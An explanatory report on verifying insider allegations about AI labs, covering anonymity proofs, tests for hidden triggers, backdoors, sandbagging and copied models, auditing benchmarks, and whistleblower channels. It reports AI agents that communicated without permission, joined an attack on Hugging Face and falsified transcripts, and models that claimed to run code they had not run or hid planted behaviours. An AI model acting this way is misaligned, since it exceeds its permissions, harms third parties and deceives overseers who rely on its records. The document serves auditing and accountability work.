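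Suppose 80% of genuine sources could prove control of an account, and 1.6% of false sources could do so without being caught. The likelihood ratio is then 50, which would raise a 2% chance that the source is genuine to 51%. If hiding the address lets 4% of false sources through, the ratio falls to 20 and the chance rises only to 29%. These figures are invented, but the source's anonymity does reduce the verifier's certainty somewhat.

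An employee could also make a proof for a friend, or sell one, with little risk of the company identifying them. A verifier can prevent someone from reusing an old proof by making up a phrase during the conversation and asking the source to include it in the signed message, but the source might still pass the phrase to an accomplice inside the company.

Contractors and interns often have email addresses at the same domain as permanent staff. If a company has 3,000 permanent staff and 1,000 contractors and interns, all equally likely to send proof of an address, there is a one in four chance that the sender is a contractor or intern. A contractor may still have seen the misconduct, but a summer intern can produce the same proof as someone who claims to lead a safety team.

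These proofs also don't protect a verifier against a plant sent by the accused company. A company controls its own mail server, so it can sign an email from an employee who doesn't exist, as Londhe and colleagues acknowledge. It can also give anyone a real account.

A former employee might have kept an email they sent home from work. Its signature can still be valid, although domains typically change their keys every 6 to 24 months. But an old email can't contain a phrase the verifier has just made up, so someone who stole it could use it equally well.

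### How proof of access shrinks the crowd

None of these methods shows that the source had access to what they describe, and proving access makes the source easier to identify. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, 60 of them work on one team, and 6 members of that team can open a particular file. The anonymity set is everyone who could be the source, given what is known. The table assumes that each person in the set is equally likely to be the source.

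| What the source has proved | Anonymity set | Chance of naming the source with one guess | Chance that the source could open the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at the company | 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Works on the team | 60 | 1.7% | 10% |
| Could open the file | 6 | 17% | 100% |

If the set has N members, a guess at the source's name has a 1/N chance of being right, and the chance that the source could open the file is 6/N. Both probabilities rise by the same factor as N falls, so proving team membership multiplies each by 50. Better cryptography can't change this, because both depend only on how many people fit the description.

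An investigator inside the company could single out one person among 3,000 with about 12 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, since each answer can halve the group. The team of 60 would take about six questions, and the six people with the file would take at most three. Some of those questions are easy to answer. For example, if two of the six were on holiday when someone copied the file, only four are left.

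A ring signature can hide a source among 3,000 colleagues, but the details of their story can still narrow the list of suspects. If the source describes a file that only six of those colleagues are likely to have seen, the company can infer that the source is probably one of the six. Rivest and colleagues write that the minister in their example, who leaks a story about the prime minister, would have "perfect protection" even if a judge forced the journalist to hand over the signed document. That is true of the signature, but the prime minister would still have only two suspects if only two ministers were in the room during the misconduct.

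A source can reveal more to a journalist than to the public. They could prove to the journalist that they had access, while the published story mentions only an employee. The company then learns less than the journalist, unless it obtains the journalist's notes. The source can reveal even less by having a lawyer check their identity and their access to the file, then tell the journalist only that the client was in a position to know. But the journalist then has to rely on the lawyer's judgement of the technical evidence, and few lawyers could tell a real test log from a forged one.

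## Can the alleged model behaviour be tested without trusting the source?

A journalist who can't judge a leaked test log can still ask a researcher to test the model. Suppose a claimed insider says that mentioning certain products makes a lab's public chatbot invent security problems. If a researcher asks about those products and the chatbot does invent problems, the source's identity and motives matter much less, because someone who can forge a badge or a report can't easily make another company's model misbehave on request.

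If the trigger works, the researcher has confirmed how the model behaves, but not the allegation that someone at the lab trained it to behave that way or knew about it.

### What access each claim requires

| Access | What it can test | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | Triggers, and secret instructions that change its answers | Whether anyone planted the behaviour or knew of it |
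| The weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) | Copying from another model, and hidden behaviours whose trigger the source doesn't know | Who decided on it, and why |
| The training data | Contaminated benchmarks, and examples that taught the model a trigger | Whether the company handed over all the data |
| Internal records | Incidents, decisions, and claims about unreleased models | Whether the records are complete |

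Many tips take more than one kind of access to check. If a source says that a lab trained its chatbot to run down rivals and that managers hid it, any customer can start to test the first claim, but checking the second requires staff messages. The verifier should ask the source for a version of the claim specific enough to be proved false. Almost any answer from the model would fit "the model is secretly manipulative", but an afternoon of testing could disprove "it invents security problems for these eight products".

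Sandbagging is hard to test even with access to the model's weights, because a model that won't do a task gets the same low score as one that can't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise in which investigators at first classified only one of five models correctly and suspected all three harmless ones.

### How to run the test

Suppose the source names eight rival products that supposedly set the chatbot off.

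1. The researcher writes down the prediction before testing, including the model version, what counts as an invented problem and how many products must show the effect.
2. The researcher writes fresh questions. The source's own wording might cause the effect, for instance by asking what is wrong with the product.
3. For each named product, the researcher adds a control, a similar product with a similar security record that the source did not name, and asks the same questions about both.
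4. The researcher puts all the questions to other companies' models. If those models invent the same problems, they probably all learned them from the same web pages.
5. Raters who don't know which products the source named judge the answers, with the product names removed and the order shuffled.
6. The researcher saves every answer with its date, model version and settings before anyone contacts the company. Publishing a fingerprint of the file makes it possible to prove later that nobody has changed it.

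The raters then have 16 sets of answers, one for each product. They know that eight of the products came from the source, and they have to pick those eight. If the chatbot treats all 16 products alike, any choice of eight is as likely to be right as any other. The number of possible choices is:

16! / (8! × 8!) = 12,870

The raters therefore have a 1 in 12,870 chance of picking all eight by luck. A real effect might not produce a perfect score, so the researcher also needs to know the probability of getting a slightly lower score by luck.

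| Named products picked correctly | Ways to get exactly this score | Chance of doing at least this well by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 in 12,870 |
| 7 | 64 | 1 in 198 |
| 6 | 784 | 1 in 15 |

Seven correct answers are good evidence of a real difference, but six are not. The researcher should set the pass mark before seeing any answers, because it is tempting to decide afterwards that six was enough.

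A model can answer the same question differently each time, so it helps to ask each question about 20 times. This gives a more reliable picture of each product, but the sample size is still 16, not 320, because anything peculiar to a product can affect all 20 answers about it.

The calculation also depends on fair controls. If the eight named products have worse security records, the raters could pick them out even when the chatbot is honest. A very small probability doesn't rule out this mistake. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes an existing test for whether two models are related. For two separately trained models, the test put the chance of unrelated models showing similarity as strong as theirs at about 1 in 100,000. Both models had probably learned from the text used in the comparison, which made them similar even though they were unrelated.

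### Oddities found by searching

The biggest risk is that a hoaxer finds the triggers by trial and error. They could ask the chatbot about 500 products, pick out eight for which it happened to invent problems, and present them as a secret list. Those eight would pass the test because the chatbot does treat them differently, even though nobody at the lab planned it.

The chance that a false source found working triggers by searching matters far more than the chance of a lucky score. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 2% chance that the source knows of a planted behaviour, and that with real triggers the raters would pick all eight 80% of the time. If luck were the only other explanation, a perfect score would have a likelihood ratio of about 10,300 and would raise the probability to 99.5%. But if one false source in 100 has found triggers that work equally well, the ratio drops to about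 99 and the probability rises only to 67%.

Searches of this kind have found strange behaviour that nobody is known to have planted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. An earlier large-scale automated search had found prompts that made the model claim to have run computer code when it hadn't, but the paper's own test prompts showed no sign of this. Someone with the prompts from the earlier search could say that Alibaba had secretly trained the model to lie about its work, and the prompts would work for any journalist who tried them.

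Searching for a suitable input can also make one company's model look like a copy of another's. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on a method that compares models by how they process a chosen input. After 100 rounds of searching, the similarity score of two unrelated models rose from 28% to 95%.

The best defence is to ask the source for the rule behind the list. If the rule is "every product from companies that have sued the lab", the researcher can test products that fit it but that the source never named. A hoaxer who picked eight oddities out of 500 products will probably have no rule that predicts new ones. The researcher can also ask the chatbot about several hundred products. If it invents problems for dozens of them in no obvious pattern, the source's eight examples are unremarkable.

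Timing can rule out that a source found a trigger by searching the public model. An employee who learns of the trigger before the model's release can write it down and publish only a fingerprint of the file. If the trigger then works on the released model, the employee can reveal the file, and anyone can check that it existed before outsiders could query the model. Few sources will have thought of this, but a dated message sent to a lawyer before the release would work nearly as well.

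When a model's weights are public, people can use software to search for strings that look like gibberish but push the model towards an answer they have chosen. A meaningless phrase is therefore not necessarily better evidence than a list of products.

A model's confession is weak evidence too. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, pressed a model with no planted behaviour to name its hidden goal. It often made one up, such as keeping users engaged or promoting its developer. Up to 9% of its answers matched a planted behaviour that the researchers were studying in other models. A source who asks a chatbot the same leading question 50 times could easily collect a few alarming screenshots.

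### Grok's hidden instructions

In two cases in 2025, users of Grok, the public chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed undisclosed instructions without help from an insider. In February, Grok briefly held back unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts that Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, confirmed that a rogue employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. He said xAI had reversed the change once users pointed it out.

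In May, Grok began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. Those questions worked as controls, because a chatbot without a special instruction would be unlikely to raise the subject. Anyone could check by asking Grok a new question while the behaviour lasted. Screenshots alone would have been weaker evidence, since people post the strangest of many answers.

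xAI then admitted that someone had changed Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes, said the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Like Meta's confirmation of its leaked chatbot rules, this embarrassing admission settled that the instruction existed.

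Even after the admission, outsiders could not tell who was responsible. xAI called both changes unauthorised, but an outsider would need its access logs and staff messages to check that. Outsiders also could not confirm how much of Grok's behaviour the May change explained. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that when Grok later cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, xAI attributed that answer to the same change.

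xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions from then on. This makes a future tip easier to check, because a verifier can compare the published text with how Grok behaves. But the published text may differ from what xAI is running, and it can't reveal a behaviour that comes from training.

### Was Llama 4 trained on the test?

The day after Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, someone claiming to have resigned over the project anonymously posted an accusation that was harder to check. According to the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the poster alleged that company leaders had suggested mixing test questions from various benchmarks into the last stage of training to make the results look acceptable. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on test questions and said it would never do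 so.

Anyone could download Llama 4, so outsiders could look for signs of contamination by writing new questions of the same type and difficulty as the published ones. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 published questions right but only 70% of 500 new ones. The standard error of that difference is about 2.7 percentage points, so a 10-point gap is unlikely to be luck. The new questions might be harder, so the researcher has to give both sets to other models. If their scores drop by only one point, the first model's 10-point drop is suspicious.

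A clear gap would not show that anyone had cheated, because benchmark questions circulate on the web and a company can collect them by accident. The absence of a gap would not disprove the allegation against Meta either, because the post, as translated, said only that leaders had suggested the idea. Checking that would require messages or witnesses from inside the company.

People soon found a different problem with Llama 4's results, which was that the model Meta entered on LMArena was not the one the public could download. Visitors to LMArena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and Meta's entry came second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The entry's name included the word "Experimental", but heise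 online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that nothing indicated to readers that the score did not apply to the public version. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the downloadable model to its rankings.

This makes the anonymous post slightly more believable, since a company that showed off a specially tuned model might cut other corners, but it doesn't confirm the post. The post, in its translated form, was about training a model on test answers, which is different from tuning one to please voters. The only evidence on that accusation was the word of an unidentified person against that of an executive with an obvious interest in denying it.

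The same kind of selection that produces false triggers can also inflate scores. According to a press report copied to the Nexa mailing list, researchers who analysed 2 million votes from the site found that a small group of favoured developers could test many versions of a model privately and release only the best one. If a company enters ten equally good versions and each score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

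### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released a model called Pangu Pro MoE for anyone to download. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis arguing that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the author gave no name and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The author's identity hardly mattered for the central claim, because other people could also download the weights and measure them.

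Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer contains four tables of numbers that control which earlier words the model attends to. Yoon and colleagues calculated each table's standard deviation, which measures how widely its numbers are spread. They plotted these values from the first layer to the last, giving four curves for each model. They then rescaled the curves so that only their shapes mattered and measured how closely one model's curves followed another's.

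The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a known common origin also matched closely. For example, a model that NVIDIA made by retraining Meta's Llama had curves almost identical to the original's.

The 0.927 correlation is a good reason to investigate further, but it is weaker evidence of copying than it first appeared. Two curves that both rise steadily from the first layer to the last will correlate strongly even if the models are unrelated. Interpreting the score requires knowing how often unrelated models score that high, and a dozen models, many of them from the Qwen family, are too few to estimate that.

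HonestAGI also found the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had used other open-source code according to the usual standards, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported. The copyright line is strong evidence that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code. It is only weak evidence that Huawei copied the weights, since a company can use borrowed code to run a model it trained itself.

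Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the laboratory as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". According to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*, an anonymous person who claimed to work at Huawei then posted an allegation that the company had used other companies' models to catch up with rivals such as DeepSeek.

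The post seemed to corroborate the analysis, but HonestAGI's accusation was already public, so anyone could have written a story to fit it. The post and the analysis may also concern different things. If Huawei had trained Pangu on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, Pangu would have learned from that model without inheriting its weights. Comparing the weights would not reveal this, and Huawei's carefully worded denial could still be true.

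The dispute was never properly settled. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, and a year later *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reported that no neutral party had been able to rerun the numbers. The paper introduces a tool to make such checks routine. One of its tests compares individual weights at matching positions in two models. A compressed copy of one model scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. That gap is far more convincing than the one in the Pangu analysis, but someone can defeat the test by deliberately rearranging the weights.

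Bin Adil and Aamir's tool identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With 107 comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. They consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, so it reports only that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model. It gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. A journalist could reasonably use the same wording.

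### When the source doesn't know the trigger

An employee may have heard that a model behaves badly in some situations without knowing which ones. Researchers use auditing games to study how hard such behaviour is to find. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and other teams try to discover it. In a game at Anthropic in 2025, three of four teams found a hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would. Most outside verifiers have the same limited access as the fourth team, though we can't conclude from one failure that access made the difference, since that team may have been unlucky or less skilled.

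*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a repeatable benchmark. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, in copies of one of Meta's models. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to admit it, which made 56 models. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

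| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest type of model to audit, average across tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest type of model to audit, average across tools | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second AI to write many opening passages, which the model under test then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did worse. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably find more. But allowing ten guesses is generous, because a journalist can't publish ten accusations in the hope that one is right.

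These rates are for investigators who start without knowing what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a suggested behaviour is much easier than thinking of the right one. One of their models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary conversation, but anyone who had heard a rumour about it could have checked in minutes. A tip that names the behaviour can therefore be valuable even if it is otherwise vague.

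Kane and colleagues offer a test for exactly this situation, provided the tester can retrain the model. They train it on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but allow the training to change only a small, random share of the adjustable numbers. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere picks it up quickly, while a model without it needs more training. The result is a ratio:

recovered behaviour = score after limited training / score after full training

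With 5% of the adjustable numbers free to change, the Qwen model scored 0.64 for pretending to have run code. It scored 0 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the earlier search had not found in it. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model they were built on, even though the training examples only resembled the planted behaviours. But Kane and colleagues chose those seven, by criteria fixed in advance, because each showed its planted behaviour clearly compared with the original, so the method may work less well on a model whose hidden behaviour is fainter.

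Prasanna and colleagues used a less direct method, training a fresh model to imitate the answers of an AuditBench model that had learned to conceal its behaviour. The imitator picked up the hidden behaviour more readily than the concealment. When asked directly, the original models revealed the behaviour about 22% of the time and the imitators 65%, with each imitator measured at the stage of training when it revealed it most often. Nearly all of this gain disappeared when the imitator started from a different base model than the original. A lab could use the method on its own models, but outsiders usually lack a suitable starting model when the original's weights are secret.

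All these findings except the Qwen result come from behaviours that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether tools that work on planted behaviours also work on those that arise naturally.

Some triggers are practically impossible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how to build a backdoor triggered by a digital signature, the tool behind signed email. The altered model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. A tester without the private key needed to create one could send questions for years and never trigger the backdoor. The proof relies on standard assumptions in cryptography and covers testers who can only query the model. For certain simpler training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that even someone with the weights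 and the training data could not detect a backdoor.

Nobody has shown that an AI company has done this, and most known ways of planting a trigger work by adding examples to the training data. But the result means that no amount of questioning can prove a model free of hidden triggers. It also means that an insider who has the key can demonstrate it by adding signatures to new questions that the verifier chooses. A hoaxer could not have found those signatures by searching, so if a few of the signed questions trigger the behaviour, the source almost certainly has the key.

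### When the test finds nothing

A company can change its model at any time, including after it learns of a tip. xAI reversed Grok's February instruction as soon as users complained, so anyone who tested for it a few days later would have found nothing and might have dismissed a true report. The source may also have used an internal version that behaves differently from the public one, or misremembered what triggered the behaviour.

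A failed test should therefore lower a verifier's confidence in a claim, but not to zero. Suppose the verifier gives the claim a 20% chance of being true. If a real behaviour would still appear in the test half the time, and a false claim would always fail, a failure lowers that chance to about 11%. If the verifier has good reason to think the model hasn't changed, and a real behaviour would appear 95% of the time, a failure lowers it from 20% to about 1%.

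An outsider can sometimes tell whether a company has changed a model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to fingerprint a model. The tester asks many times for a single word or part of a word, records how often each answer comes up, and compares the pattern with an earlier one. In a trial with 165 models, one setting of the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of true matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. A researcher can take a fingerprint on the day a tip arrives and, if the behaviour later disappears, take another to check whether the model has changed.

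Companies update their models for many ordinary reasons, so a changed fingerprint doesn't prove a cover-up. A company could also hide the behaviour without changing the model, by adding a filter that blocks one phrase, so an unchanged fingerprint doesn't rule out a cover-up. *DistDNA* (2026), which describes a similar fingerprint, warns that people may read too much into such results and that serious accusations need supporting documents. Answers saved while the model still showed the behaviour are better evidence than any fingerprint.

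### What outsiders learned inside OpenAI

Outsiders can't query a model that a lab hasn't released, so they need the lab's records. The fullest public example of access to such records followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in six days at OpenAI, three outside investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

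This was enough to establish facts that no test of a public model could have revealed. About 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. If an insider had reported any of this beforehand, the investigators could have confirmed it.

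They also checked whether the records were complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected more broadly, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. A journalist with two overlapping sets of leaked files could run the same check. But both sets came from OpenAI, so the check would not expose a company that had removed the same agent from each.

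The investigators could not query the internal model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. The investigators therefore couldn't run the most useful kind of experiment, changing one condition to see whether the agents still attack. METR's account of the agents' motives relies instead on what the agents wrote at the time. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments, so even genuine company records were not entirely reliable.

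Nobody could read so much material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and expected that they had missed other mistakes. They saw no sign that the agents had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation. It set the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had handled its own inquiry. METR's report would therefore not have helped an insider who alleged that managers had obstructed that inquiry. OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, although METR stated that it had marked every omission important to its conclusions. METR took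 no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the work. It also acknowledged that, while drafting, it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some of its decisions.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. The criticism is fair about the choice of questions, because a company that sets them can keep outsiders away from its worst decisions, but it is less fair about the evidence. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data when they asked.

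METR wants more than occasional invitations. It has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For now, a verifier with a tip about an unreleased model needs the company's cooperation, a second insider, or a regulator with legal powers to demand the records.

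## How do reporting channels decide which insiders to act on?

An insider at an AI lab who wants to report a hidden behaviour can go to a regulator, the company's own hotline, a newspaper's encrypted inbox or a nonprofit. Only the regulator can force the company to hand over records. To screen out false reports, some channels make people identify themselves or sign a sworn statement first, while others accept anything and leave their staff to sort it.

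| Channel | Who may report | Anonymous? | Follow-up questions | Who checks, and with what powers | What deters false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to an AI provider | Yes | Anonymous inbox | AI Office, which can demand documents and access to models | Loss of legal protection |
| EU complaint tool | Anyone | No | Direct contact | AI Office | The sender's name is on file |
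| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with a claim for an award | Anyone | Yes, through a lawyer | Through the lawyer | SEC staff, who can issue subpoenas | Perjury law, and payment only for results |
| Company channel | Mainly staff | Often | Varies | The company, which holds all the records | Dismissal |
| SecureDrop | Anyone | Yes | Anonymous inbox | Journalists, with no legal powers | Nothing |
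| Third Opinion | People working on advanced AI | Yes | Anonymous inbox or call | Outside experts, who judge a question and not the facts | Nobody acts on the question, so a hoaxer gains little |
| Psst | Insiders | Yes | Through the service | Lawyers, with no legal powers | The user can choose to wait for a similar report |

### The EU's whistleblower tool

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In November 2025 it opened a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to the companies that provide these models. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies qualify, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. But an anonymous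 user can claim a connection without proof, so staff have to test the claim by asking questions.

The European Commission gives each user of its reporting channel a secure inbox, where they can answer questions without revealing their name. As in a live interview, staff can hold back a detail they already know until the user has described their own work. However, a written exchange gives an impostor more time to consult a chatbot.

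The AI Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, it reports back on what it has done. A confirmation of receipt gives a journalist almost no evidence that a source is genuine, since a hoaxer would receive the same message.

Three dedicated staff members receive all reports made through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with anyone else, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI advised the Commission on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral reviewer, and it says it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

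EU law protects whistleblowers from retaliation if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when they reported it. They don't need proof of a violation, so an engineer who misreads a test result in good faith keeps the protection. Because a protected source can still be wrong, a verifier shouldn't treat protected status as evidence for the claim.

That protection has covered reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The EU's July amendments postponed several of the act's requirements, but *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, shows that the article on whistleblowers kept its original start date. If a company now dismisses or demotes someone after a report, it has to prove that the report was not the reason.

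Many AI lab employees fall outside the protection. An engineer in California may use the tool, but EU law protects only people whose working relationship it governs. Koivula and Koch also warn in a guide to the rules that it is unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. Many of the most serious allegations concern models that no customer has used. Koch founded AIWI and campaigns for stronger protection, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate this gap to the people he encourages to report.

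No public figures show how many reports the tool has received or how many led to an investigation. The AI Office has unusually strong powers to check a report. It can demand documents from a company and fine it for misleading answers. If the documents aren't enough, it can require access to the model, including source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. It can also order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. A credible tip about an unreleased model could lead to the kind of access that METR's investigators had only because OpenAI invited them.

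The AI Office quickly began using these powers, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It is not publicly known whether a whistleblower prompted any of them. The office's capacity to test models is limited, since the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

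### When the EU wants a name

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) describes two channels besides the whistleblower tool. Anyone can use the complaint tool, but they must identify themselves to the European Commission and give contact details. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel and must send a signed form, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*.

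The logic seems to be that insiders need anonymity because they risk their jobs, while an ordinary customer can give a name with little risk. But the complaint tool does not accept complaints about the act's main duties for general-purpose models. A member of the public could use it to report that a chatbot manipulates people in a prohibited way, but not that the company failed to assess the model's risks. The two researchers who discovered OpenAI's agents on a German wiki had no professional connection to OpenAI, so on a strict reading neither tool would have suited a report about how OpenAI managed those risks. They could still have written to the AI Office directly, and they got results by going to Reuters.

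### Paying for results at the SEC

The SEC's whistleblower programme is worth studying because it has taken tips from strangers since 2011 and publishes figures. However, the SEC enforces American securities law, so a secret trigger in a chatbot concerns it only if the company misled investors about the trigger.

Anyone can send the SEC an anonymous tip, but an anonymous tipster who wants an award must go through a lawyer. The tipster signs the report under penalty of perjury. The lawyer checks their identity, keeps the signed original and sends the SEC a version without the name. The tipster must also agree in advance that the SEC can have the original if it suspects a deliberate lie, so a tipster who lies can still be prosecuted.

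A whistleblower can receive 10 to 30% of what the SEC collects, but only if original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. A hoaxer who invents a fraud would earn nothing. The SEC can also permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That rule covers award claims, not tips, so it does little to stop someone who only sends many tips.

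Two people have done that. The table combines figures from the SEC and Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* with a 2024 total from the whistleblower law firm Phillips & Cohen.

| Fiscal year | All tips | From the same two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 18,000 | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| 2024 | about 25,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |

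In 2024 the pair sent more than half of all tips, or about 38 a day. In 2025 their share fell to 44%. Total tips rose by 8% that year, but tips from everyone else rose by more than a third. The SEC gives no reason for the increase, and AI-written tips are only one possible explanation.

Two prolific senders are a small problem because staff who recognise them can set their tips aside together. Someone with a language model could send 14,000 tips under 14,000 names, each in a different style, and staff would have to consider them separately. If the EU tool's three staff received the 15,000 tips that the SEC had from everyone else in a year, each person would have about 23 tips to assess every working day, with 20 minutes per tip. The EU tool serves a much smaller group and probably receives far fewer, but one person with a language model could send it thousands more.

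Outsiders can also provide useful information. In the 2024 fiscal year, about 62% of the people who received awards were insiders and 38% were outsiders, such as investors and competitors, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). A rule that admitted only insiders would have excluded more than a third of the recipients. Outsiders may be less useful in AI cases than in securities fraud, which often leaves traces in public accounts, but people outside OpenAI found the wiki and users noticed Grok's hidden instructions.

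Of the 47 people who received awards in 2024, 27 had prompted the SEC to open an inquiry and 20 had added significantly to one already under way. So a tip that repeats a known allegation can be valuable if it adds a document or names a witness, but an automatic duplicate filter might discard it.

Paying only for results also hurts honest people. The SEC denied awards to 275 people in 2025, and its total payout fell from more than $255 million to about $60 million. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* reports advocates' warnings that such denials will make people less willing to speak. The rise in tips doesn't suggest this has happened yet, but most people who reported in 2025 couldn't have known that year's totals, and a count of tips doesn't show how many came from well-placed employees.

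### California's law and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of companies that develop the most advanced models when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law covers reports that the company has broken SB 53 and reports of dangers that could be catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold for catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

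Critics say the law offers less protection than it appears to. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The final text protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A training engineer who found a secret trigger might not qualify, and would then have to rely on older laws that mostly protect reports of illegal acts. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for what they could disclose.

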